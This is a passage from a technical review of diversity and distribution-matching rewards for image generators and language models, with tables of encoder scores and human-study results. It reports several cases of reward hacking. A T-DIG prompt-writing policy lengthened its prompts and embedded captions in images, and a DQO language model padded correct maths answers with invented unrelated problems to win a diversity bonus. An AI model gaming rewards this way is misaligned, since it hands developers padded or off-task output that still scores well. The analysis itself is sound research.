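| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
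| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features cut Inception's own ratio by 76%, but the average ratio for the other five encoders fell by only 20%, from 16.0 to 12.9. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to encoders not used in training, but most of it was specific to Inception. Training on any other single encoder lowered the average for the remaining five by 32% to 43%. Training on three encoders together lowered the average for the other three by 57%.

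The six-encoder average can exaggerate progress because it includes the encoders used in training. It also depends heavily on SigLIP2 and CLIP, which have the largest ratios. When the developers trained on SigLIP2, more than half of the fall in the average came from the SigLIP2 ratio.

Selecting models by FID would have favored the wrong ones. Training on the newer encoders DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2 raised FID to 4.89, 6.42 and 7.71 respectively, but the developers found that the resulting models generated objects with better structure than the Inception-trained model did.

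They also trained larger versions of pMF and three sizes of another generator, JiT, on Inception features alone. These runs were twice as long as those in the first table.

| Generator | FID before | FID after | Six-encoder ratio before | Six-encoder ratio after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 0.73 | 9.09 | 6.19 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
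| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

All six generators ended with almost the same FID, although their six-encoder ratios ranged from 4.86 to 22.48. The ratio improved for every pMF model and worsened for every JiT model.

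The architecture may not be the reason. JiT normally generates an image in 50 steps, and FD-loss training also turned it into a one-step generator. The "before" figures for JiT come from the 50-step version. Without FD-loss, JiT-L had an FID of 292 and a ratio of 215 when run in one step, so training greatly improved the one-step model, though it remained worse than the 50-step one. The learning rate was also ten times higher for JiT.

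### Recall and human preferences

Recall rose in all six runs and ended slightly above the 0.66 of real validation images. Precision, the share of generated images that are close to real ones in feature space, fell. For pMF-B it went from 0.81 to 0.76, while real images score 0.75. The original generator probably produced images that were too typical of their categories, and matching the real covariance spread them out.

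JiT-B's recall rose from 0.50 to 0.67 while its six-encoder ratio got worse. Naeem and colleagues showed that odd outputs can inflate recall, so the increase doesn't establish that people would see more variety.

The developers asked 17 people to compare pairs of image grids and choose the one with higher visual fidelity. Each grid had nine pictures, both grids in a pair showed the same ImageNet category, and participants didn't know where either came from. Over 2,929 votes, they preferred the models trained with FD-loss to the original ones for all three families of generator tested: pMF, JiT and iMF, another one-step generator.

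In a second set of comparisons, participants still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator, the largest pMF model. The model nevertheless had the better FID, 0.77, which was less than half that of the real photographs.

All the FD-loss models in this study were trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes don't show what people think of the models trained on Inception alone. The votes don't measure diversity either, because the question was about fidelity.

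### Artefacts that improve the score

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use "Fréchet hacking" to mean training that lowers the Fréchet distance while the images, or their scores with other encoders, get worse. In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but added visible artefacts.

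A pairwise diversity bonus would probably not reward a shared pattern much, because the pattern does little to spread embeddings apart. But the pattern can lower the Fréchet distance by bringing the average embedding closer to that of real images. This exploit is therefore better evidence that coverage terms can be gamed than that diversity bonuses can.

The same conflict appeared in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features and tracked CLIP as a held-out encoder. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. A developer who watched only the Inception ratio would have kept training, even though the CLIP ratio was getting worse.

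A stress test by the developers of FD-loss went further and included a score that directly rewards variety. The Inception Score is

IS = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

where p(y|x) is the set of category probabilities that Inception gives to picture x, and p(y) is their average over all pictures. The score rises when Inception is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many categories. Real validation images score 232, and the maximum for 1,000 categories is 1,000.

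To break the Inception-based scores, the developers over-optimised them on pMF-B with 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score reached 660 and FID improved to 2.09, but the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The six-encoder ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66. The setting was extreme, but it shows that backpropagation can train a generator to produce bad pictures that a frozen network classifies confidently and into varied classes.

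### An encoder that learns alongside the generator

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoders being frozen. If an encoder barely responds to some kind of artefact, a generator can keep producing that artefact for as long as training lasts. Their method, AdvFD, adds an encoder that changes during training:

1. Keep SigLIP, Inception and MAE frozen, and make a trainable copy of Inception.
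2. Hold all the encoders fixed and update the generator to reduce the three frozen distances, plus a small multiple of the distance measured by the trainable copy.
3. Hold the generator fixed and update the trainable copy to increase the distance between real and generated images. A limit on the size of the gradient keeps each update small.
4. Repeat, updating the trainable copy once for every two updates of the generator.

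Like Mao and colleagues' updated classifier, the trainable encoder can learn to respond to an artefact that the generator has started to rely on. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones. A standard GAN's second network gives each image a single score, whereas AdvFD's encoder produces features, and the Fréchet formula compares the means and covariances of those features between real and generated images.

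The trainable encoder has an easy way to cheat. Multiplying all its features by c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², so it can increase the distance without finding any new difference between real and generated images. AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features:

ψ̄(x) = (ψ(x) − μ_r)(Σ_r + εI)^(−1/2)

Here ψ(x) is the trainable encoder's embedding, and μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of its embeddings of real images. The constant ε, set to 0.001, prevents division by values close to zero. After whitening, the real features have a mean of zero, a variance of about one in every direction and almost no correlation with one another.

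If a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on real images, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 on generated ones, the raw distance is 2² + 2² = 8. Doubling the feature raises the distance to 32. Whitening divides the differences by the real standard deviation of 4, so the distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and doubling the feature leaves it unchanged.

In practice the protection is approximate, because ε is not zero and AdvFD estimates the real statistics with a running average that lags behind the encoder. But removing whitening still raised JiT-B's FID to 10.69 and made its images much worse.

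The next table compares AdvFD with FD-loss trained on the same three frozen encoders. The held-out ratio is the average for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses the same split of encoders into training and held-out sets.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | Held-out ratio, FD-loss | Held-out ratio, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
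| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The held-out ratio fell by 29% to 41% for JiT, but by only 6% to 7% for these two pMF models. It also depended on the weight given to the trainable encoder's distance. On JiT-B, all four weights tested improved the ratio, and Gao and colleagues used the one with the best result for their main JiT runs. If they chose it for that reason, the ratio was no longer a fully independent check.

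They also tested whether the gain came from updating the extra encoder or simply from having one. When they froze the extra encoder, an additional copy of Inception, JiT-B's held-out ratio was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone, so the updates matter. But Inception was already one of the three frozen encoders, so the test only gave more weight to a network that is easy to exploit, and doesn't show that adding a different frozen encoder would fail.

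In another comparison, FD-loss trained for extra steps to match AdvFD's running time. The held-out ratio rose slightly to 8.63, and FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71. Because FID, one of the scores FD-loss was optimising, also got worse, the result looks more like unstable training than hacking.

Starting from a pretrained encoder worked better than starting from random weights, which gave a held-out ratio of 7.63. The evidence for AdvFD is encoder scores and selected pictures, with no human votes. It covers only ImageNet at 256 by 256 resolution.

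### Whether several frozen encoders are enough

Choosing one better encoder does not solve the problem. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) took the largest pMF model, already trained with FD-loss, and trained it further using DINOv2 as the only encoder. On another ratio in which real validation images score 1, based on the sliced Wasserstein distance, the model's DINOv2 score fell from 1.81 to 1.01. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

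Their own method, iRDM, trains on ten frozen encoders. It replaces the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(g, r)] + E[k(r, r′)]

Here g and g′ are embeddings of generated images, r and r′ are embeddings of real ones, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart. Reducing the first term pushes generated images away from one another, much as a pairwise diversity bonus does. The second term pulls them towards real images, and the third doesn't depend on the generator. Unlike the Fréchet distance, this measure can detect differences beyond the mean and covariance.

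iRDM also adjusts the weight of each encoder. An encoder's weight is zero once its distance reaches that of real images, and the encoders furthest from that level get the most weight. This removes the reward for pushing an easy encoder's score below the real one. In a short test, the adjustable weights gave almost the same average over 14 encoders as equal weights, 1.88 against 1.90, but lowered the worst encoder's ratio from 4.83 to 3.49, compared with 4.06 for equal weights.

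After full training, the average ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.30 over all 14 encoders, from 2.08 to 1.20 over the ten training encoders, and from 1.98 to 1.54 over the four held-out encoders. The gap above the real score of 1 therefore shrank by 81% on the training encoders and 45% on the held-out ones. Much of the improvement carried over to encoders that the generator had not trained on, but scores from the training encoders still overstated it.

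Even 45% may be too high, because some of the held-out encoders are closely related to ones used in training. DINOv2 and the first version of SigLIP were held out, but training used their successors, DINOv3 and the second version of SigLIP. The least similar held-out encoder was the image compressor from the FLUX generator, and its ratio didn't improve, moving from 1.35 to 1.36. But that encoder may be a poor measure of realism, since several weaker generators score below 1 on it.

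*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) accounts for this overlap by treating only CLIP as a strictly independent check, because DINOv2 belongs to the same family as one of the training encoders. Its results also confirm Inception's weakness. In a group of generators trained on features from different pretrained encoders, the one trained on features copied from Inception came last on all but one of the CLIP and DINOv2 measures.

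Feng and colleagues argue that, with a varied enough set of encoders, a generator can reach a distance of zero only by matching the real distribution. This claim is too strong if the distance is calculated separately for each encoder and the results are added up. For example, the real photographs might show equal numbers of brown poodles, black poodles, brown labradors and black labradors, while the generator draws only brown poodles and black labradors, in equal numbers. The distance would be zero for an encoder that captures only colour and for one that captures only breed, because the share of each colour and each breed is right, even though black poodles and brown labradors are missing. Real encoders capture both colour and breed, but they could miss subtler combinations in the same way.

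The generator can also match the overall distribution while producing images that don't fit their prompts. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues combined each image's features with those of its caption when they trained a text-to-image model, FLUX.2 [klein]. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the model scored 0.826 with caption features and 0.801 without them.

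To check iRDM without relying on the encoders, Feng and colleagues used PickScore, a model of human preferences that iRDM had not optimised. PickScore gave iRDM's ImageNet pictures higher scores than those of the generator iRDM started from in 71.2% of matched pairs. But it also scored them higher than real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, so a high PickScore is weak evidence that the pictures look real.

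## Image sets optimised for difference, and what people see in them

Unlike a coverage term, a pure diversity bonus does not use real photographs as a reference. Harrington and colleagues optimised sets of four images for this kind of score and then asked people which sets looked more varied.

### Searching for noise that gives four different images

The search leaves the prompt, the generator and the encoder unchanged. It draws four random noise inputs, generates an image from each, scores the set and passes the gradient back through the encoder and the generator to the noise. It maximises

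λ_q · Q + λ_div · D + λ_reg · K

Q is the average quality of the images and D is the diversity of the set. K is the average, over the four noise inputs, of

K(z) = (d − 1) log |z| − |z|²/2

where z is a noise input made up of d numbers.

The researchers measured quality with either CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, or HPSv2, a model of human preferences built on CLIP. The basic version of D is the mean pairwise cosine distance between DINOv2 embeddings of small patches. It compares patches in the same position in two images, so moving a dog from the left of the frame to the right in one of them would probably raise the score.

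The K term keeps the noise at a plausible length but does not limit its direction. K is highest when |z| = √(d − 1), which is about 128 for a generator with 16,384 noise values, and it falls by about 1 when the length is off by one unit. An input in which every value equals 1 has a length of exactly 128, so K is almost at its maximum, although random sampling would never produce that input.

The noise stayed fairly ordinary after the search. Its values still had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and most of the change was in the lowest third of the spatial frequencies, which form broad patterns across the image.

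This led Harrington and colleagues to try "pink" noise, which has extra power at low frequencies. Without any search, pink noise raised the mean DreamSim distance from 0.262 to 0.296 on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, and from 0.307 to 0.362 on the larger Flux.1 [schnell]. Gaming can't explain this gain, because the encoder plays no part in drawing the noise. Much pinker noise produced patchy artefacts.

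The search stops when the diversity score reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. On Flux, if an image's HPSv2 score drops too low, the search also returns that image to its last acceptable noise.

When the researchers compared diversity objectives on SDXL-Turbo, they allowed 50 to 100 steps and set a target score at which each search would stop. The target was 0.9 for DINOv2, DreamSim and LPIPS, and four times the starting score for colour histograms and the Vendi score. The colour histogram search ended at an average of 0.376, exactly four times its starting average of 0.094, so the final scores partly reflect where the researchers chose to stop. The Vendi score starts near 2 and cannot exceed 4, so that search could almost never stop early.

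### How far a gain on one encoder carries over

The table shows the average scores after each search on SDXL-Turbo. Brackets mark the measure that the search optimised. The pixel measure shrinks each image to 32 by 32 pixels and compares the raw colours. The determinant is the log-determinant that Chen and colleagues use for language models.

| Search objective | DINOv2 | DreamSim | LPIPS | Pixels | Vendi | HPSv2 |
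|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.249 | 0.643 | 0.279 | 2.00 | 0.263 |
| DINOv2 | (0.892) | 0.476 | 0.799 | 0.436 | 3.65 | 0.260 |
| DreamSim | 0.718 | (0.763) | 0.786 | 0.407 | 2.92 | 0.243 |
| LPIPS | 0.680 | 0.383 | (0.852) | 0.370 | 2.28 | 0.269 |
| Colour histogram | 0.661 | 0.401 | 0.726 | 0.408 | 2.33 | 0.259 |
| Pixels | 0.684 | 0.362 | 0.768 | (0.492) | 2.32 | 0.268 |
| Determinant | 0.787 | 0.477 | 0.778 | 0.444 | 4.00 | 0.261 |
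| Vendi | 0.791 | 0.486 | 0.782 | 0.440 | (4.00) | 0.259 |

Every search raised every measure of diversity, with the largest gain in the measure it optimised. When a search raises the score from its target encoder a lot and other scores only a little, part of the gain is specific to that encoder. The encoder may be detecting a real difference that the others don't, or the search may have found changes that raise only that encoder's score without making the images more diverse.

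Gains in DreamSim and DINOv2 distance aren't directly comparable, because ordinary samples already have a DINOv2 distance of 0.588, which leaves less room to rise. The DreamSim search raised DreamSim distance by 0.514 and DINOv2 distance by 0.130, while the DINOv2 search raised them by 0.227 and 0.304. The wider gap between the DreamSim search's two gains therefore doesn't by itself make it the more suspicious of the two main cases.

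Comparing searches on a single scale is safer. The DINOv2 search achieved 44% of the DreamSim gain from a direct DreamSim search, and the DreamSim search achieved 43% of the DINOv2 gain from a direct DINOv2 search. By this measure, gains carry over about equally well in both directions.

The results are less reassuring when each gain is divided by the standard deviation between prompts. The DreamSim search raised the DreamSim score by 5.8 standard deviations and the DINOv2 score by 1.6. The DINOv2 search raised the DINOv2 score by 3.7 and the DreamSim score by 2.6. The DreamSim search may therefore have relied more on changes specific to its encoder, but this conclusion depends on the unit used to measure the gains.

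DreamSim and the Vendi score are again too closely related to DINOv2 to provide much independent evidence about the DINOv2 search. LPIPS and the pixel measure are more independent, and the pixel measure uses no network. The DINOv2 search raised pixel distance 74% as much as a search that optimised pixel distance directly. The pixel measure shrinks images to 32 by 32 pixels, which would almost erase a faint adversarial pattern, so these images must differ in their broad layout or colours.

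Some of the pictures show clear gaming. The DreamSim search sometimes blurred one image in the set, which moved its embedding away from the others without adding anything a user would want. DreamSim also caused the largest drop in HPSv2. The colour search favoured plain backgrounds in different colours, since large uniform areas efficiently separate colour histograms. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

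The search fails differently under LPIPS. If the starting image lacked a surfboard that the prompt asked for, the search never added one, because changing what is already in the image can raise LPIPS distance. Harrington and colleagues suggest giving more weight to quality and prompt matching.

### The human study

Harrington and colleagues showed people two grids of four images and asked which had "higher variety". They used the 80 GenEval prompts that name a single object, and collected ten answers for each pair of grids. They compared their method with ordinary random sampling and with an earlier method by Parmar and colleagues, which generates 64 candidates and keeps the four that best combine CLIP prompt matching with DINOv2 distance.

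The next table gives the win rates of the DINOv2 search for three fast image generators, along with the mean DINOv2 distances on the same prompts.

| Generator | Distance, random sampling | Distance, selection | Distance, noise search | Wins against random sampling | Wins against selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.382 | 0.520 | 0.731 | 90% | 78% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.494 | 0.695 | 0.752 | 85% | 66% |
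| SDXL-Turbo | 0.529 | 0.667 | 0.808 | 89% | 91% |

People clearly saw more variety in the optimised sets than in random ones. The percentages appear to be shares of prompts won, since each unrounded figure is a whole number out of 80. Individual votes may therefore have been less one-sided.

The encoder gain only roughly predicted what people saw. SANA-Sprint had the smallest gain over selection and the lowest win rate. PixArt-α had the largest gain, but SDXL-Turbo had a higher win rate.

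The human study asked only about variety, so a blurred picture or a set of coloured backgrounds could win. Prompts for a single object also leave the generator a lot of freedom. The search on Flux still raised DreamSim distance from 0.197 to 0.285 on prompts averaging 67 words, but the human study did not include such long prompts.

In a second set of comparisons on SDXL-Turbo, people preferred image sets optimised with the determinant or the Vendi score to those optimised for average DINOv2 distance. Harrington and colleagues attribute this to the formula, because one very different image can raise an average but isn't enough to produce a high score for the whole set. But the embeddings also differed. The average used patch embeddings, while the determinant and the Vendi score used DINOv2's single embedding of the whole image. The preference may therefore come partly from using embeddings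 that respond less to where things are in the frame.

With the determinant as the objective and HPSv2 as the quality term, the Vendi score on SDXL-Turbo rose from 2.0 to 4.0 for essentially every prompt. HPSv2 also rose slightly, from 0.284 to 0.292. Four unrelated images would get a Vendi score of 4.0, yet the four images for each prompt are supposed to show the same subject. Four real photographs of dogs would be a useful benchmark. If they scored well below 4, the search would have pushed the embeddings further apart than those of real photographs of the same subject.

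Neither diversity measure in that experiment is an independent test, because both are closely related to the objective. On Flux, where the researchers gave diversity a hundredth of the weight, the Vendi score stopped at 2.75 and HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for rare clusters

Changing a generator's weights to make its output more varied is an older idea. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to sort the people in a batch of images by skin tone, and the diversity reward was highest when every category was equally common. Such a reward measures only the chosen attribute, so a policy can't raise it with blur or new backgrounds unless they change the classifier's output.

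Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, reward visual differences in general. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt and measure the DreamSim distance d between every pair.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), and use spectral clustering to divide the images into groups that are similar to one another.
3. Give every image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster.
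4. Add 0.7 times the bonus to the image's quality reward and train with GRPO.

If 16 images form clusters of 12, 3 and 1, each image in the largest cluster gets a bonus of 1.15, each in the middle cluster gets 2.31, and the single image gets 4. Once an image is alone in its cluster, moving it further away does not increase its bonus. This removes the incentive for extreme distances, but one blurred image can still get the full bonus. If the number of clusters is fixed in advance, the method will also split a set of nearly identical images and reward trivial differences between them.

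DiverseGRPO also penalises the squared distance between the policy's prediction and the reference model's, but only in the first four denoising steps. It targets early steps because DreamSim distances suggest that the first third of the steps determines about two thirds of the diversity.

When Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained with PickScore, the DreamSim distance was 0.152 with DiverseGRPO and 0.128 with ordinary GRPO, at almost the same PickScore. But DreamSim was also used to compute the diversity bonus, and it was the only reported measure that compared the policy's images with each other. The other diversity measures, including FID, compared them with the original model's images. FID improved from 56.2 to 43.1, which is evidence from a separate encoder that the policy drifted less, but the restraint on early steps could have caused this improvement without the bonus. The remaining evidence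 consists of quality scores and selected pictures.

Liu, Li and colleagues, a separate team, retrained DiverseGRPO to compare it with their own method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. They tested two generators with two preference rewards and measured diversity in four ways. DiverseGRPO beat plain GRPO on every measure in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with HPSv2, DiverseGRPO had a higher DreamSim distance than plain GRPO (0.407 against 0.387) but a lower Vendi score (31.5 against 33.8). Plain GRPO with a KL penalty had nearly the same DreamSim distance as DiverseGRPO, at 0.403, and a higher Vendi score, at 35.7.

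Across the four settings, DiverseGRPO recovered only 8% to 23% of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had removed.

### T-DIG: variety along a named attribute

A general diversity score doesn't account for what a user wants to vary. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the attribute in ordinary words, such as "dog breeds" or "time of day". The policy is a language model that turns one prompt into four, and a frozen image generator produces images from them, so the policy can change the images only through the prompts it writes.

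The encoder, TPIPS, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. It takes an image and the attribute, and should give two images similar embeddings if they look alike in that respect, even if they differ in others. The diversity bonus is the Vendi score of these embeddings, rescaled so that four identical images score 0 and four unrelated ones score 1.

The reward subtracts three penalties from this bonus:

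- Twice the average shortfall in VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers yes when asked whether the image shows the original prompt. The threshold is the average score of ordinary samples for that prompt.
- A tenth of the average excess length. Each new prompt may add 20 words to the original, so a 60-word version of a 10-word prompt is 30 words over its limit of 30 and costs 0.1.
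- A twentieth of the average shortfall in HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences.

The length penalty is meant to limit changes to attributes the user didn't ask to vary. Someone who asks for different clothes may get four long prompts that also change the weather, the street and the camera position. Long prompts can also exceed the generator's input limit, so the end of the prompt has no effect on the image.

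Khanuja and colleagues trained the policy with and without these penalties, using FLUX.2 [klein] as the generator. Each row below adds one penalty to the row above it.

| Reward | TPIPS diversity | VQAScore | HPSv3 | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Diversity only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| Prompt-matching penalty added | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
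| Length penalty added | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| Preference penalty added | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

When diversity was the only reward, the score nearly doubled. The images may really have differed from one another, but they stopped showing what the prompt asked for. This is clear evidence that a trained policy can game a diversity bonus from a frozen encoder without adversarial pixels.

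Each penalty stopped one exploit, but the policy learned another. After prompt matching was added to the reward, the prompts grew to 123 words. After a length penalty was added as well, the policy sometimes wrote prompts that asked for the original prompt as a caption inside the image, which raised VQAScore without improving the scene. The DDPO policy exploited LLaVA in the same way, by putting lettering in its images. The preference penalty returned HPSv3 to the untrained policy's level.

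Even the full reward had limits. When training went on too long, the policy began to add extra people and excessive detail.

To test the finished system, 58 participants wrote 405 pairs of a prompt and an attribute. Other people then compared T-DIG's images with those from another method, scoring both sets from 1 to 10 for variety in the requested attribute and for match to the prompt. Three people rated each pair, and a majority found T-DIG's set more varied in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on the generator and the other method.

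The comparison with the untrained policy isolates what optimising against TPIPS added. The trained policy ran at half strength, the default setting.

| Method | TPIPS diversity, average of four generators | Human variety score, range over generators |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.17 | 2.4 to 3.9 |
| Untrained policy | 0.28 | 5.6 to 6.9 |
| Trained policy | 0.36 | 7.4 to 8.3 |

People could see the gain from training, so TPIPS rewarded real variation and not only its own errors. But more than half of the improvement over random sampling came from asking a language model for prompts that vary the attribute. When a set had to be both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt to win, the trained policy beat the untrained one in only 48% to 58% of cases.

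General-purpose encoders can show that images differ, but not that they differ in the requested way. On the generator Qwen-Image, the sampling method CADS had a DINOv2 Vendi score of 0.50, close to the fully trained T-DIG policy's 0.54, and it scored higher than T-DIG on the DreamSim version. CADS scored lower on TPIPS, at 0.29 against 0.38. Because T-DIG was optimised for TPIPS, the human ratings are better evidence that its images varied in the requested way.

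Participants' comments show that leakage and narrow variation remained. One complained that a woman's hair colour changed between images, although they hadn't asked for that. Another wanted different styles of yukata, a light Japanese robe, and got similar ones in different colours. Camera angle was the most common failure, and rewriting the prompt can't fix it if the generator doesn't follow instructions about viewpoint.

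### When the training encoder also grades the result

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows why the human ratings matter. It also trains a language model to rewrite prompts for a frozen generator, here Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method, DARS, divides each image's reward by its local density:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|yᵢ − yⱼ|² / 2h²)

Here yᵢ is the DINOv2 embedding of image i, and h, set to 20, determines how close two images must be to count as neighbours. An image in a crowded region has a high density and keeps little of its reward.

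Shekhawat and colleagues also used DINOv2 for both measures of image diversity and to help choose the model. They kept the checkpoint with the highest Vendi score on validation prompts after the reward had levelled off. The only other diversity measures used CLIP's text encoder to score the wording of the prompts.

The largest gain came when the quality reward was 1 for any image whose CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded 0.20, and 0 otherwise. For a small Qwen3 policy on everyday captions, the Vendi score of 64 images rose from 9.5 with plain GRPO to 20.1 with DARS, while average CLIP similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The reward gives no extra credit for similarity above 0.20, so the policy could match the prompt less closely to make the images more varied, until similarity neared the threshold.

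When the reward also counted CLIP similarity and aesthetics above the threshold, the Vendi score rose from 8.8 to 13.0 and CLIP similarity stayed at 0.24. CADS, which needs no training, reached 12.9 with a CLIP similarity of 0.26. The DARS results include no human ratings or scores from an unrelated image encoder, so they can't show how much of the added DINOv2 spread people would notice.

### Whether the noise-search results apply to trained weights

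The human study of noise search shows that increasing DINOv2 distance can lead a generator to produce variety that people see. It is weaker evidence about where a long training run would end up. The search ends within 150 steps and starts afresh for every prompt, so a trick found for one prompt can't spread to others. The frozen generator also limits which images the search can produce. Training that changes the generator's weights removes both restrictions.

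Noise search is in one respect a harsher test than GRPO, because it follows the encoder's exact gradient while GRPO uses only scores. But GRPO could still learn to produce blur or plain backgrounds without a gradient, because a generator can produce them by chance. Some other training methods use the reward's gradient to update the generator's weights. When Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on a human-preference reward, the images became over-detailed and full of fine noise.

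Noise search also started from the original generator's variety and increased it, whereas methods such as DiverseGRPO are mostly meant to limit the variety lost when a generator is trained on quality. People can see that loss. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 20 evaluators chose which of several models best delivered the requested variety. For variety of tone, 26.7% of choices went to the original FLUX model and only 7.7% to a version trained with Flow-GRPO, the standard form of GRPO for this kind of generator.

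The closest human evidence on methods that change the generator's weights comes from *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), which adds a constraint on "perceptual entropy" to preserve visual variety during training. Twenty graduate students and researchers made 100 comparisons between its images and Flow-GRPO's. They judged the new method's images more varied in 82% of comparisons and had no preference in 10%. They were nearly evenly split on quality, favouring the new method in 38% and Flow-GRPO in 43%.

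Those comparisons covered only 20 pairs of image sets, and the opposing sets came from a model that had already lost much of its variety. Winning 82% of the time against that model is a weaker result than the 85% to 90% that noise search achieved against an original generator. A direct test would train one generator's weights on DINOv2 distance, search its noise to raise the same score, and show both sets to the same people alongside ordinary samples.

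## Language models rewarded for spread-out sentence embeddings

Developers can give a language model the same kind of diversity bonus by replacing the image encoder with a sentence encoder. Chen and colleagues do this in DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), the method behind their city recommendations and padded maths answers.

### How DQO adds the bonus

1. The policy writes a group of k answers to one prompt, normally four.
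2. A small frozen sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each answer into an embedding.
3. DQO builds the matrix L of cosine similarities and credits each answer with the amount by which log det(L + I) would fall without it.
4. It adds the credit to the answer's quality reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy, with a KL penalty.

Before the KL penalty, answer yᵢ to prompt x therefore earns

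r(x, yᵢ) + α · log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) )

where r is the quality reward, L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i, and α sets the weight of the bonus.

Chen and colleagues prove that the credit lies between 0 and log(1 + k), but the actual range is narrower. With four answers, an answer's credit is log(5/4), or 0.22, if all four are identical, and log 2, or 0.69, if it is unrelated to the other three. At α = 1, their usual setting, an answer can therefore gain at most 0.47 by being different. They divide the quality rewards by an observed maximum, so a top answer is worth about 1. A policy would lose more by replacing an excellent answer with a worthless one than it could gain in credit.

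They also derive the ideal policy for choosing a whole group of answers at once. Each answer becomes a vector that points in the direction of its embedding and grows longer with its reward and its probability under the reference model. When α equals β, the ideal policy picks each group with probability proportional to the squared volume its vectors span. A real policy generates each answer independently, so it can only approximate this by spreading its probability over more kinds of answer.

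### Correct answers followed by unrelated problems

The padding exploit appeared on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, when the quality reward depended only on the final answer. In the published example, the policy correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins. It then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

Padding an answer with unrelated text can raise its advantage. Suppose all four answers in a group are right and identical, except that one ends with unrelated text as long as the answer itself. If the encoder averages token vectors, the padded answer has a similarity of 0.71 to the others. It gets a credit of 0.49, while each plain answer gets 0.26. All four have the same quality reward, so only their credits differ. If GRPO standardises the total reward, the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the plain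 ones get −0.58.

The incentive to pad remains when every answer is padded. Four copies of the same answer with different unrelated endings earn 0.56 each, while four plain copies earn 0.22 each. A different solution method could also earn credit, but it might lead to a wrong answer, a risk that adding an extra problem after the final answer avoids.

Chen and colleagues tried to block the exploit by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and answer embeddings. The policy then padded its answers with text that superficially resembled the prompt. For example, one prompt was a word problem about how many hours Bobby's lunches and work breaks add up to over five days. The policy correctly answered five, then made up and answered a new problem about how long Bobby walks a dog that is on a diet.

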